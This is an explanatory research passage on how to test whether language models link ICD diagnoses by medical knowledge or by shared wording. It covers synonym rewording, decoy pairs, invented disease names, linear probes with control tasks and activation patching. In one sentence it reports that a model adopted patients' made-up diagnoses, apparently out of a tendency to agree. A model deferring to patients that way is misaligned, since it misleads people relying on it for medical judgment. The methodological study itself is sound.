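The description of a diagnosis contains words shared with other diagnoses, but a language model also needs it to identify the patient's disease. Removing the description will therefore worsen the performance of both a model that matches words and a model with excellent medical knowledge.

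The two imaginary models from the test with four groups of pairs illustrate the problem. Model A relied mainly on real links, and model B mainly on shared words. Suppose a researcher replaces every description with a meaningless identifier, and both models then name the second diagnosis in 5% of pairs, whatever the group:

| Group | Model A: before | Model A: drop | Model B: before | Model B: drop |
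|---|---|---|---|---|
| real link and shared words | 90% | 85 points | 80% | 75 points |
| real link only | 70% | 65 points | 15% | 10 points |
| shared words only | 30% | 25 points | 70% | 65 points |
| neither | 5% | 0 points | 5% | 0 points |
| average | 48.75% | 43.75 points | 42.5% | 37.5 points |

The average drops are similar, although the models work in opposite ways. The drops within each group differ between the models, but each drop is just the original percentage minus 5 points, so the researcher could have told the models apart without removing anything. The ablation adds only the 5% figure, which is how often a model names a diagnosis when the input has no information about the patient's disease.

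Good performance with codes alone is just as hard to interpret. If a chat model names lung cancer (C34) when given only the code for cancer of the windpipe (C33), any of the five explanations could still apply, even lexical overlap, because the model may recall the wording of both descriptions. The choice of pairs therefore matters as much in this test as when the model is given the descriptions.

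Distinguishing medical knowledge from word matching needs a smaller change that removes the shared words but leaves the disease recognisable, such as replacing "chronic kidney disease" with "chronic renal failure". A model that links diagnoses by medical knowledge should give much the same answers for both names, while one that matches words should change its answers to fit the new wording.

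## Rewording descriptions while keeping the disease the same

Replacing a description with a synonym removes the shared words but still identifies the patient's disease, whereas deleting the description hides the disease. The replacement shows how many of a model's correct links on linked pairs, and false links on decoy pairs, depend on wording.

Type 2 diabetes and diabetes insipidus are a convenient decoy pair because one of them already has a synonym. In 2022 an international group of specialists proposed renaming the hormonal form of diabetes insipidus "arginine vasopressin deficiency", partly because hospital staff had confused it with ordinary diabetes. The new name shares no words with "Type 2 diabetes mellitus". If a model links the two diseases under the old name but not the new one, the word "diabetes" probably caused the mistake.

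No published study appears to have tested language models on pairs of diagnoses by rewording the descriptions while keeping the diseases the same. Ermilova and colleagues, who asked whether models rely on wording, used only the official descriptions. The nearest evidence comes from drug names, exam questions and ordinary English sentences. It shows that language models can depend on wording, but it doesn't measure how much they do so when linking diagnoses.

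### Writing two versions of each pair

A researcher would start with linked pairs on which patient records and doctors agree, and decoy pairs that doctors consider unlinked. Each pair needs one version with shared words and one without. Changing one of the two descriptions is often enough:

| Codes | With shared words | Without shared words | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C33 and C34 | "Malignant neoplasm of trachea" and "Malignant neoplasm of bronchus and lung" | "Cancer of the windpipe" and "Malignant neoplasm of bronchus and lung" | yes |
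| N17 and N18 | "Acute renal failure" and "Chronic renal failure" | "Acute renal failure" and "Chronic kidney disease" | yes |
| E11 and E23.2 | "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" and "Diabetes insipidus" | "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" and "Arginine vasopressin deficiency" | no |

For the kidney pair, the official wording is the version without shared words. Including some pairs like this helps because otherwise a model that simply does better with official wording would appear to rely on shared words. The prompt should also leave out the codes, since a model could use them to identify the disease however it is described.

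Synonyms are easy to find, but using them can change which disease is described. Rayeed and colleagues collected alternative disease names from Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who types "juvenile diabetes" to the article on type 1 diabetes. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a test of how well models explain medical images in plain language, lists replacements for single words, such as "kidney" for "renal" and "tumor" for "neoplasm". It also lists "neck" for "cervical", which is right for a scan of the spine but would turn cervical cancer into neck cancer.

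Automatic replacement can make similar mistakes. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used a program that looks up synonyms for each medical term and picks the one with the closest embedding. One of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. A model that changes its answer after a faulty swap may be right to do so, but the test would count this as reliance on wording.

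Clinicians need to confirm that the original and reworded descriptions mean the same disease. Another language model is a poor substitute. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), gpt-5.4-mini judged whether sources supported claims and agreed with doctors about as well as experts do. However, one of its two common errors was treating clinically equivalent terms as different. Clinicians may also disagree about whether two terms are synonyms, since some use "chronic renal failure" only for the later stages of chronic kidney disease.

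Rewording can change answers for reasons other than the loss of shared words. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), programs that sort medical papers by type of study did worse as the researchers replaced more terms with synonyms. A useful control is a second rewording of about the same length that keeps the shared words, such as "Malignant neoplasm of the windpipe". If this changes the answers as much as "Cancer of the windpipe" does, the loss of shared words can't be the reason.

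The two names should also be about equally familiar to the model. Nobody can measure familiarity directly, but *When helpfulness backfires* estimated it for drugs by counting how often each name appears in several large collections of training text. The same method would work for disease names.

The simplest question is whether people with one disease are more likely than others of the same age to have the other. Chat models can give different answers to the same question, so the researcher should ask it several times. With 400 pairs, two versions and five repeats, that makes 4,000 questions.

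If the model lists diagnoses instead of answering yes or no, the researcher has to decide whether two names mean the same disease. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) did this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American thesaurus that treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same concept. On one set of exam questions, the thesaurus was enough to decide between 81% and 92% of the comparisons for every model except GPT-5.6 Luna, for which the figure was 71%. Long, specific names often had no entry.

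### A worked example

Imagine a test with 200 linked pairs and 200 decoy pairs, all of which share words in their official wording. The researcher counts how many a model accepts as linked before and after removing the shared words:

| | Official wording | Shared words removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| linked pairs accepted | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) | −5 points |
| decoy pairs accepted | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) | −20 points |

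Removing shared words lowers the share of linked pairs the model accepts by only 5 percentage points, to 75%, so it must have another way of recognising most of them. The same change lowers its rate of false links by 20 percentage points, eliminating 40 of the 60. The other 20 may come from the ICD hierarchy, from a tendency to answer yes, or from disease names that often appear together in medical writing.

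A test that used only linked pairs would miss most of the effect of wording. It would find an effect of only 5 points and suggest that wording hardly matters, although a doctor using the model would see many false links between diseases with similar names.

The totals can also hide changes in individual pairs. A fall from 160 to 150 could come about in either of these ways:

| Linked pairs accepted | Model C | Model D |
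|---|---|---|
| in both wordings | 150 | 130 |
| only in the official wording | 10 | 30 |
| only after rewording | 0 | 20 |
| in neither | 40 | 20 |

Model C changed its answer for 10 pairs, always from yes to no. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 10 would go the same way in about two of every thousand tests. Model D changed its answer for 50 pairs, 30 in one direction and 20 in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so there is little evidence that removing shared words made model D less likely to accept a link. Its answers are unstable, though. If about 50 answers also change when the researcher repeats the same questions in the official wording, rewording did not cause the instability.

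### When the model does not know the synonym

A model may fail on a rare synonym because it hasn't learned the term. For example, "arginine vasopressin deficiency" appears in far less text than "diabetes insipidus". The researcher should therefore first ask the model to define each name or to choose its official description from several similar ones.

Suppose the model doesn't recognise the new name in 20 of the 200 linked pairs, and 8 of the 10 lost links are among those 20. Only 2 of the other 180 pairs lose their link, so the effect of wording falls from 5 percentage points to about 1.

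The problem is easier to overlook with decoy pairs, because a model that doesn't know the new name will often reject the link and be right by accident. Suppose 40 false links disappear across 200 decoy pairs, but 25 of them are in the 50 pairs where the model doesn't know the new name. The other 150 pairs lost only 15 false links, so wording explains a drop of 10 percentage points, not 20.

A model can also give a correct answer without recognising a term. *TxAgent* (2025), which presents a system that answers questions about medicines, replaced drug names with descriptions of what the drugs do and counted an answer as correct only if the model also identified the drug. Under this rule, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B dropped to 20.1%. The paper suggests that models may guess some answers from the description alone.

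*Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) tested whether embedding models could match reworded diagnoses to the right code. ChatGPT reworded the descriptions of 100 American ICD-10 codes ten times each. For example, a model should match "Multiple pregnancies" to O30, "Multiple gestation". The test measures whether a model recognises a disease when its description is reworded, but not which other diseases the model links to it.

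A model that recognises the synonym may recall the official name and match its words internally, so an unchanged answer on a linked pair is weak evidence of medical knowledge. Decoy pairs also help here, because a model that matches the words it recalls should still accept the decoys under their new names.

### Where shared words misled earlier models

Testing models on cases where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer comes from research on ordinary sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used a lexical-overlap heuristic, which accepts the second sentence if all its words appear in the first. A model using this heuristic would wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

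Judging links by similar names gave the right answer in 2,158 training examples and failed in only 261, so models could do well in training without learning anything better. Similar names also usually coincide with real links in the ICD, so a model could learn the same rule from medical text.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models on thousands of new sentence pairs, half of which contradicted the rule or a stricter version of it. On that half, accuracy was usually below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did best on the pairs that tested shared words alone, but it still got every example wrong when the second sentence reversed who did what to whom. All four models had scored well on the standard test, where shared words usually indicated the right answer.

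These models are very old, and a later study, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. It measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on pairs where shared words help, minus accuracy on pairs where they mislead. In the worked example above, the model correctly accepts 80% of linked pairs and rejects 70% of decoys in the official wording, so its score would be 10 points. A model that always said yes would score 100 points, even though it ignored the wording. The diagnosis test avoids this flaw by comparing two wordings of the same pair.

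### Swapping brand and generic drug names

Drugs suit rewording tests because most have a generic name and at least one brand name. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a test called RABBITS from two sets of medical exam questions. They began with 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brand names. After several rounds of checking, a doctor chose one brand for each of 525 generics. Two doctors also removed questions in which swapping the names had changed the meaning, for example where the brand was a skin cream but the patient received the drug through a vein.

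This left 726 questions. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average when brand names replaced generic ones, but the effect varied:

| Model | Generic names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |

Gallifant and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test on matching brand and generic drug names. The larger models were more than 97% accurate, so their lower scores can't come mainly from not knowing the names. But choosing the right name from a short list is easier than recalling it in the middle of an exam question, and the generic names were much more familiar than the brand names. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

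The models may also have memorised some of the questions. Two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra medical training scored much higher than the original, but they lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, while the original lost 7. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that such models are overfitted to the exam questions. Researchers testing pairs of diagnoses can reduce the risk of memorisation by writing new questions.

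RABBITS is out of date, since it tested models from 2024 or earlier. It also measured the effect of changing a name, not of removing words that two names share. Some of the drop may come from losing useful clues, because a generic name such as amoxicillin indicates the type of drug and many brand names don't.

Later rewording studies suggest that some changes of wording cause little trouble. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all old by 2026. They mostly handled synonyms well but did worse when sentences were reordered. In one example, the diagnosis for a patient with chronic lung disease stayed correct after a synonym swap but changed to fluid in the lungs, which was wrong, after reordering.

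*RetiJev* (2026) trained a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to grade eye disease from clinical notes in a standard wording. The model's accuracy was 99.6% on new notes in that wording, 83.0% on paraphrases and 78.1% on paraphrases by an unfamiliar language model. The accuracy of a general model with 27 billion parameters and without this training fell less, from 87.2% to 84.7% and 83.3% on the same three kinds of notes. When the training data also included one paraphrase of each case, the small model's accuracy was at least 97.4% on all three. These results concern whole notes, but they suggest that a model trained only on official ICD descriptions could be much more sensitive to wording than a general chat model.

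### Invented names

A decoy can also be an invented disease. If a model confidently links "chronic renal dimitosis" to diabetes, it must have inferred the link from "chronic renal", because there is no such disease for it to know about. This inference may be sensible, but a good answer would also point out that the disease is unknown.

In the best-known experiment with an invented disease, chatbots repeated published text rather than interpreting a name, so the experiment did not test the effect of rewording. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns "bixonimania", an eye disease that researchers in Gothenburg made up. They put fake papers about it online, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later presented it as real. The supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes after too much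 screen time, as Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* explains. A model working from the name alone would probably have guessed a mental disorder, because of the ending "-mania".

*The Patient Is Always Right?* also used made-up diseases, which simulated patients suggested as their own diagnosis. Gemma-3-27B adopted them in at least 17.8% of cases on one set of exam questions. This shows that the model tends to agree with the patient, and the wording of the disease names may have had little effect.

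Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, ran a test much closer to the one needed for diagnoses, but they used drug names. Generic drug names often end in a standard affix that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. The researchers attached these endings to meaningless stems and asked ten models about the resulting names. Many models described the fictitious "dimicillin" as an antibiotic. They did so less often for "dimiglimto", whose ending is also meaningless. In the multiple-choice version, larger models tended to show the effect more strongly, perhaps because they have learned more of the endings.

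For real drugs, the team replaced the stem, the ending or both, and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct definition:

ending score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_real − p_neither)

Here p_real is the probability for the real name, p_ending is the probability when only the ending is real, and p_neither is the probability when both parts are invented. Suppose these are 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.75 for dimicillin and 0.10 for dimiglimto. The ending score is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81, so the ending alone produces most of the full name's effect. A similar score measures the stem, and the rest of the effect requires the whole name.

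Mo and colleagues applied this to 653 drugs, using definitions and then questions about treating a condition. For the second task, they measured whether the model treated the drug as real. The table shows how many drugs fell into each group for two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Main source of the answer | OLMo 3, definitions | OLMo 3, treatment | Qwen2.5, definitions | Qwen2.5, treatment |
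|---|---|---|---|---|
| ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| no reliable difference from an invented name | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

The ending mattered more for definitions than for treatment. Results from a test of disease links might therefore also depend on whether the questions are about a disease's type or the diseases that accompany it. The last row needs careful interpretation because a model that treats every name as a real drug will also show no difference. Meditron, a medical version of Qwen2.5, came close to doing this in the treatment task.

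Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, says in its summary *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that the model depended more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in its training text. The study supports this only for definitions, where the correlation was −0.21. For treatment questions, the correlation was −0.06 and not statistically significant.

The ending of a drug's name is often a useful clue, but it can mislead in the same way as a decoy pair. OLMo 3 confused antazoline, an antihistamine, with naphazoline, which works by narrowing blood vessels. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found a cruder version of this error with 220 traditional Chinese medicines. Models often inferred a product's ingredients from its name, which can be misleading. For example, New Snow Tablets contain no snow. Names weren't the only cause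 of errors. One model listed licorice for 153 of the 220 products when only 55 contain it, which looks more like a tendency to list common ingredients.

Mo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 to explain its answers for 70 real drugs that models had identified mainly by the endings of their names. It chose the right definition for 51 of them, but only 3 of those 51 explanations mentioned the ending. A chat model that links two diagnoses because of their names may likewise give a medical reason for the link.

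## Probing the model's internal representations

Researchers can examine a model's hidden states instead of relying on its explanations. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word piece. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to find out what information they contain. If a probe can distinguish linked diagnoses from unlinked ones, the hidden states contain information that correlates with disease links, but that information could be medical knowledge or just which words the diagnoses share.

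### How a linear probe works

The researcher starts with pairs of diagnoses, half of them linked, on which patient records and doctors agree. The model reads each pair in the same sentence pattern, such as "The patient has type 2 diabetes mellitus and chronic kidney disease". The researcher saves the hidden state of the last word piece at one layer, which in a model with 8 billion parameters is typically a list of 4,096 numbers. The model is "frozen", meaning that none of its own parameters change. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

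p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for linked pairs and close to 0 for the others. If h had only two values, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · h + b would be 1.5 and p would be 0.82. The researcher then tests the probe on new pairs and repeats the process for other layers.

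The model should read both diagnoses together. If the researcher instead saves a separate hidden state for each disease and joins the two end to end, a linear probe can only give each disease its own score and add the two scores. It can therefore learn which diseases have many links, but not which diseases are linked to each other. For example, it can't accept both E11–N18 (diabetes, kidney disease) and C33–C34 (cancers of the windpipe and lung) while rejecting both E11–C34 and C33–N18, because the two accepted pairs contain the same four diseases as the two rejected ones, so their total scores must be equal.

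### Testing on new diseases

A random split of the pairs into training and test sets leaks information, because the same diseases appear in both. High blood pressure, for example, accompanies so many conditions that a probe could learn to label any pair containing it as linked. If 90% of those pairs are linked, the probe will classify about 90% of them correctly in the test set without using the other disease.

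The researcher can avoid this problem by splitting the data by disease. With 1,000 diseases, the researcher might use 800 for training and 200 for testing. That gives 319,600 training pairs and 19,900 test pairs, and the researcher discards the 160,000 pairs that contain one disease from each group. Studies of general knowledge take similar precautions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) split its data so that no subject appeared in both training and validation, and *Inside-Out* (2025) filtered its training questions to remove facts that overlapped with the test.

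Near-duplicate diagnoses can still leak between the training and test sets. If type 1 diabetes is in the training set and type 2 diabetes is in the test set, the probe has practically been trained on the test disease. Keeping each ICD block entirely in one set avoids most of this leakage.

### Random labels, overlap features and pairs without shared words

A successful probe may have learned the task by itself instead of reading information that the model had organised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. A probe could succeed only by memorising the tag of each word.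 The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo, since it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

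The control needs adapting for disease links. If every pair got its own random label, a probe tested on new diseases would score about 50%, because nothing it had memorised would apply to them. A more useful control gives the same random label to all pairs that join the same two ICD chapters. The probe can then score above chance on new diseases if it can identify their chapters.

Suppose a researcher builds a test set of 1,000 pairs, half of them linked, and a linear probe gets 82% right. The same kind of probe gets 61% on the random chapter labels. Another probe, given only overlap features such as word-level Jaccard instead of hidden states, gets 74%. Simply labeling a pair as linked whenever it shares a word would reach that score if 370 of the 500 linked pairs shared a word and 370 of the 500 unlinked pairs didn't. On a further 400 pairs with no words in common, half of them linked,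 the first probe gets 70%.

| Comparison | Gap | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| hidden states (82%) and random labels (61%) | 21 points | the probe reads real links much more easily than arbitrary labels tied to ICD chapters |
| hidden states (82%) and overlap features (74%) | 8 points | the hidden states contain useful information that the overlap features miss |
| pairs without shared words (70%) and guessing (50%) | 20 points | some of that information is available even when no words match |
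| all pairs (82%) and pairs without shared words (70%) | 12 points | shared words probably help the probe, unless these pairs are harder for another reason |

The gap of 8 points could understate what the hidden states add, because the two probes may be right about different pairs. Training a third probe on both hidden states and overlap features would show whether they complement each other. The 70% result is the best evidence against word matching, because the overlap features are zero for all of those pairs and a probe using only those features could do no better than chance. But the hidden states may reflect synonyms, such as "renal" and "kidney", or the ICD hierarchy. Real links are more common between some ICD chapters than others, so a probe that recognised chapters could also beat 50% on these pairs.

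A second, stricter control for chapters shuffles the real labels among pairs that join the same two chapters. Each combination of chapters keeps its share of links, but the labels no longer match the diseases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both kinds of control in a different setting, where the misleading cue was a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better on real labels than on labels shuffled within each position, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

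Researchers disagree about how much selectivity shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural and rewards pure memorising, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, whereas in real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. For disease links, the overlap probe and the pairs without shared words test the role of wording more directly than selectivity does.

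### Facts that can be guessed from a name

Names can give away answers in an older kind of probing, which asks a model to fill in a blank and doesn't examine its hidden states. A standard test called LAMA used sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". In *E-BERT*, Poerner and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model can often guess such answers from the name, because people with Italian-sounding names frequently speak Italian. They made a harder version, LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), with two filters. The first deleted facts whose answer appeared in the subject's name. The second asked BERT whether a person's name was common in, say, French, and deleted the fact if BERT's guess matched the answer.

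Models did noticeably worse on the facts that remained after the easily guessed ones were deleted. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that on facts from Wikidata, a public database, CoLAKE's score fell from 28.8 to 20.4 and K-Adapter's from 29.1 to 23.0. The deleted facts may also have been better known, so the drop doesn't measure guessing alone.

The first filter would remove the pair E11.22 and N18 from a test of disease links, because the description of E11.22 contains "chronic kidney disease". It would keep "Hypertensive heart disease" and "Essential (primary) hypertension", since neither name contains the other, although the link is easy to guess from the names. A version of the second filter could catch such pairs by prompting a model for the condition it associates with each name, without asking a medical question. Both filters delete some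 links that a model may have learned as medical knowledge, so a good score on the remaining links is stronger evidence of that knowledge than a bad score is evidence against it.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, applied the first filter to medicine, removing easy cases such as "iron deficiency" and "iron". Their test, BioLAMA, has about 49,000 facts from three databases, in 36 types such as the symptoms of a disease or the drugs that treat it. The best model, Bio-LM, gave a correct answer first for 7.28% of the facts and had one among its top five for 18.51%. On facts from one of the databases, UMLS, its first answer was correct 8.25% of the time, less often than always giving the most common answer for each type of fact (9.67%).

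The models' answers often depended little on the disease in the question. When Bio-LM was asked for the symptoms of four different growths, its top answer was always "headache" or "pain". Sung and colleagues measured this "prompt bias" by comparing each model's answers when the subject of the sentence was hidden with its answers when the subject was shown. The correlation between the two sets of answers was above 0.6 for all the language models.

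Prompt bias can also make a model seem robust to rewording. BERT's accuracy changed least when Sung and colleagues replaced the subjects with synonyms, but BERT also had the largest prompt bias. Its answers stayed steady because it largely ignored the subject, not because it recognised synonyms. These models are small and long out of date, but the same check is easy to run on a current chat model.

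### What probes have found in medical models

Recent studies have probed medical models using whole hospital records. *Primary ICD Category Prediction using LLM-based Probing*, a preprint by Liu, Zhang and colleagues dated 27 June 2026, tested whether a frozen model's hidden states identify the main diagnosis of a hospital stay. They used 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions with one of the ten most common main diagnoses, and merged those diagnoses into seven categories, such as infections and acute kidney failure. Each record combined laboratory results and drugs, written out as text, with parts of the doctor's notes, excluding the sections that state the final diagnosis.

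The main model in the preprint was MedFound-Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and extra medical training. The team averaged its hidden states over each record at five of its 32 layers and trained a linear probe for each of those layers. At the last layer, the probe chose the right category for 87.69% of the 2,047 test admissions. Always choosing the largest category would have scored about 32%. On a more lenient measure that accepts some related categories, accuracy rose from 52% at the first layer to 89% at the eighth and 91% at the last.

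The supplement to the study adds larger models and a control much like the overlap probe. It replaces the hidden states with a weighted count of the words in each record, where rarer words count for more:

| Input to the classifier | Right category |
|---|---|
| hidden states of MedFound-Llama3-8B | 87.69% |
| hidden states of Llama-3-8B, without extra medical training | 88.37% |
| hidden states of MedGemma-27B, a larger medical model | 88.86% |
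| weighted word counts, without a language model | 88.72% |

With this many test admissions, the margin of error for each figure is about 1.4 points, so all four methods did about equally well. MedGemma's hidden states scored higher on an average that weights rare and common categories equally (0.845 against 0.762), but the rarest category, alcohol intoxication, had only seven test cases.

Liu and colleagues also masked every keyword that revealed one of the seven diagnoses, about 93,000 occurrences, and retrained the probes. MedGemma's score barely changed, at 89.06%, and the score from word counts fell only to 88.13%. Other words, perhaps the names of drugs or laboratory tests, were evidently enough to identify the category. The probe's 87.69% is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain diagnostic information, but not that they contain more of it than the words do.

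The study reports no control with random labels. It also describes its MIMIC-IV split as patient-level in one place and admission-level in another, and only a patient-level split keeps the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets. Any such overlap probably has a small effect on the results. In the older MIMIC-III records, 13.1% of test admissions came from patients who were also in the training set, and separating the patients lowered MedGemma's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

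In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of the chapters of the older ICD-9 in 11 open Qwen and Gemma models. They passed MIMIC-IV discharge notes through each model and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The best single feature for each chapter separated its notes from others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models.

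They then took the ten best features for each chapter and checked which kinds of text activated them. All ten were active on full notes from the chapter. In the Qwen models, an average of only 2.0 to 2.7 were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 on notes from a neighbouring chapter. The team concludes that the features respond to the clinical situation, not to disease names. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a long note has many more words that could activate a feature than a three-word label. The result still suggests that findings from whole notes may not apply to a chat model that receives only a code description.

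Individual features may also be less stable than one would expect from a high score. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied the same technique to a small model of patient records and recovered only 21% of the features when it repeated the training from different random starting points. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues retrained the autoencoder for one model and found similar directions for whole chapters, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835.

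### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can read information from a hidden state even when that information has no effect on the model's answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe read the direction of causation with at least 94% accuracy, but the models often gave the wrong yes-or-no answer when the true direction went against common sense. The same models were nearly always right when they chose between options A and B. A chat model might likewise encode that two diseases are unrelated but still answer "yes" when asked whether they are related, because their names are similar.

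To test use, researchers change the hidden state and measure the effect on the answer. One method removes a direction. If a probe's weights w point from unlinked towards linked pairs, the researcher can subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). The model then continues its calculation from h′. If its answers about disease links get worse while its other answers stay the same, it was probably using that direction. Removing a random direction serves as a control, since any damage to a hidden state may disturb the answers. The researcher should also train a new probe afterwards, because other directions may hold the same information.

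To test whether a model relies on wording, the most informative direction in its internal representations would be one that separates pairs of diagnoses that share words from pairs that don't. If the model matches words, removing this direction should eliminate many false links between diseases such as type 2 diabetes and diabetes insipidus. A model that relies on medical knowledge should keep its correct links after the removal.

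*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) uses a related procedure on a model that predicts ICD-10 codes. It sets each patient's three most active concept features to zero, one at a time, and records how much the probability of each diagnosis changes. This could show which concepts support a predicted diagnosis, although a concept named after a disease may also depend on wording.

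Activation patching replaces part of a hidden state instead of removing it. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a method with three runs. The model first processes a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its hidden states. The model then processes a target prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". Finally, it processes the target prompt again while the researcher overwrites one hidden state with a saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved state carried information that affects the answer.

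Two names for the same disease would make a good pair of prompts. Suppose a model wrongly links type 2 diabetes to "diabetes insipidus" but not to "arginine vasopressin deficiency", the new name for the same condition. The researcher saves the hidden states for the new name and patches them into the run with the old one. The usual measure compares LD, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", across the three runs:

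effect = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

If LD is −3 with the new name, 1 with the old name and −2 after patching, the effect is −3/−4, or 0.75. The patch moves the answer three-quarters of the way from "yes" to "no". Both names mean the same disease, so the false link must depend on a difference in how the model represents them. The difference could come from the shared word "diabetes", or the model may not have learned the new name.

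In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to study drug classes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B. They gave the models two compounds and asked which belonged to a class, such as vasoconstrictors. In a second prompt, they changed the class, for example to bronchoconstrictors, so that the other compound was correct. Patching the class name had a strong effect in roughly the first ten layers. When they patched only the outputs of one type of component, in groups of about ten layers, the largest average effect was 0.76 for the class name and 0.80 for the last word piece of the prompt.

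The team interprets this as evidence that early layers store knowledge of drug classes. But patching all the word pieces of a name before the first layer is the same as typing a different name, so a strong effect in early layers may mean only that the model hasn't yet passed the information on to other words. The team's probes have a similar weakness. They separated opposite classes, such as alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, almost perfectly even before the first layer, where a probe needs only to distinguish two fixed phrases.

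Patching can also miss a component or exaggerate its importance when the component's effect depends on the state of other components, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) showed in GPT-2. The problem grows with the distance between the original and patched states, which is a reason to use prompts that differ as little as possible.

Khwaja and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ahsan and others in which patching a patient's gender changed both the case descriptions that a model wrote and its clinical predictions. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing layers and patching hidden states in five models. Llama3.3-70B processed most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers, and its representations of drugs clustered more by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. A model may likewise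 represent two diseases as similar because they share a specialty, not a mechanism.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues added their ICD chapter directions to the hidden states instead of removing them. In the Qwen models, this produced between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The gain shows that the directions can influence a diagnosis, but a model may respond to an added direction without relying on it in normal use. ICD chapters are also too broad to show whether a model links diabetes with kidney disease.

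### Why a written explanation is not enough

Asking the model why it linked two diagnoses is much easier than changing its hidden states, but its explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Chat models write in order, so an explanation written after a list of codes can't have affected the list. An explanation written first can affect the list, but the model might have given the same codes without it.

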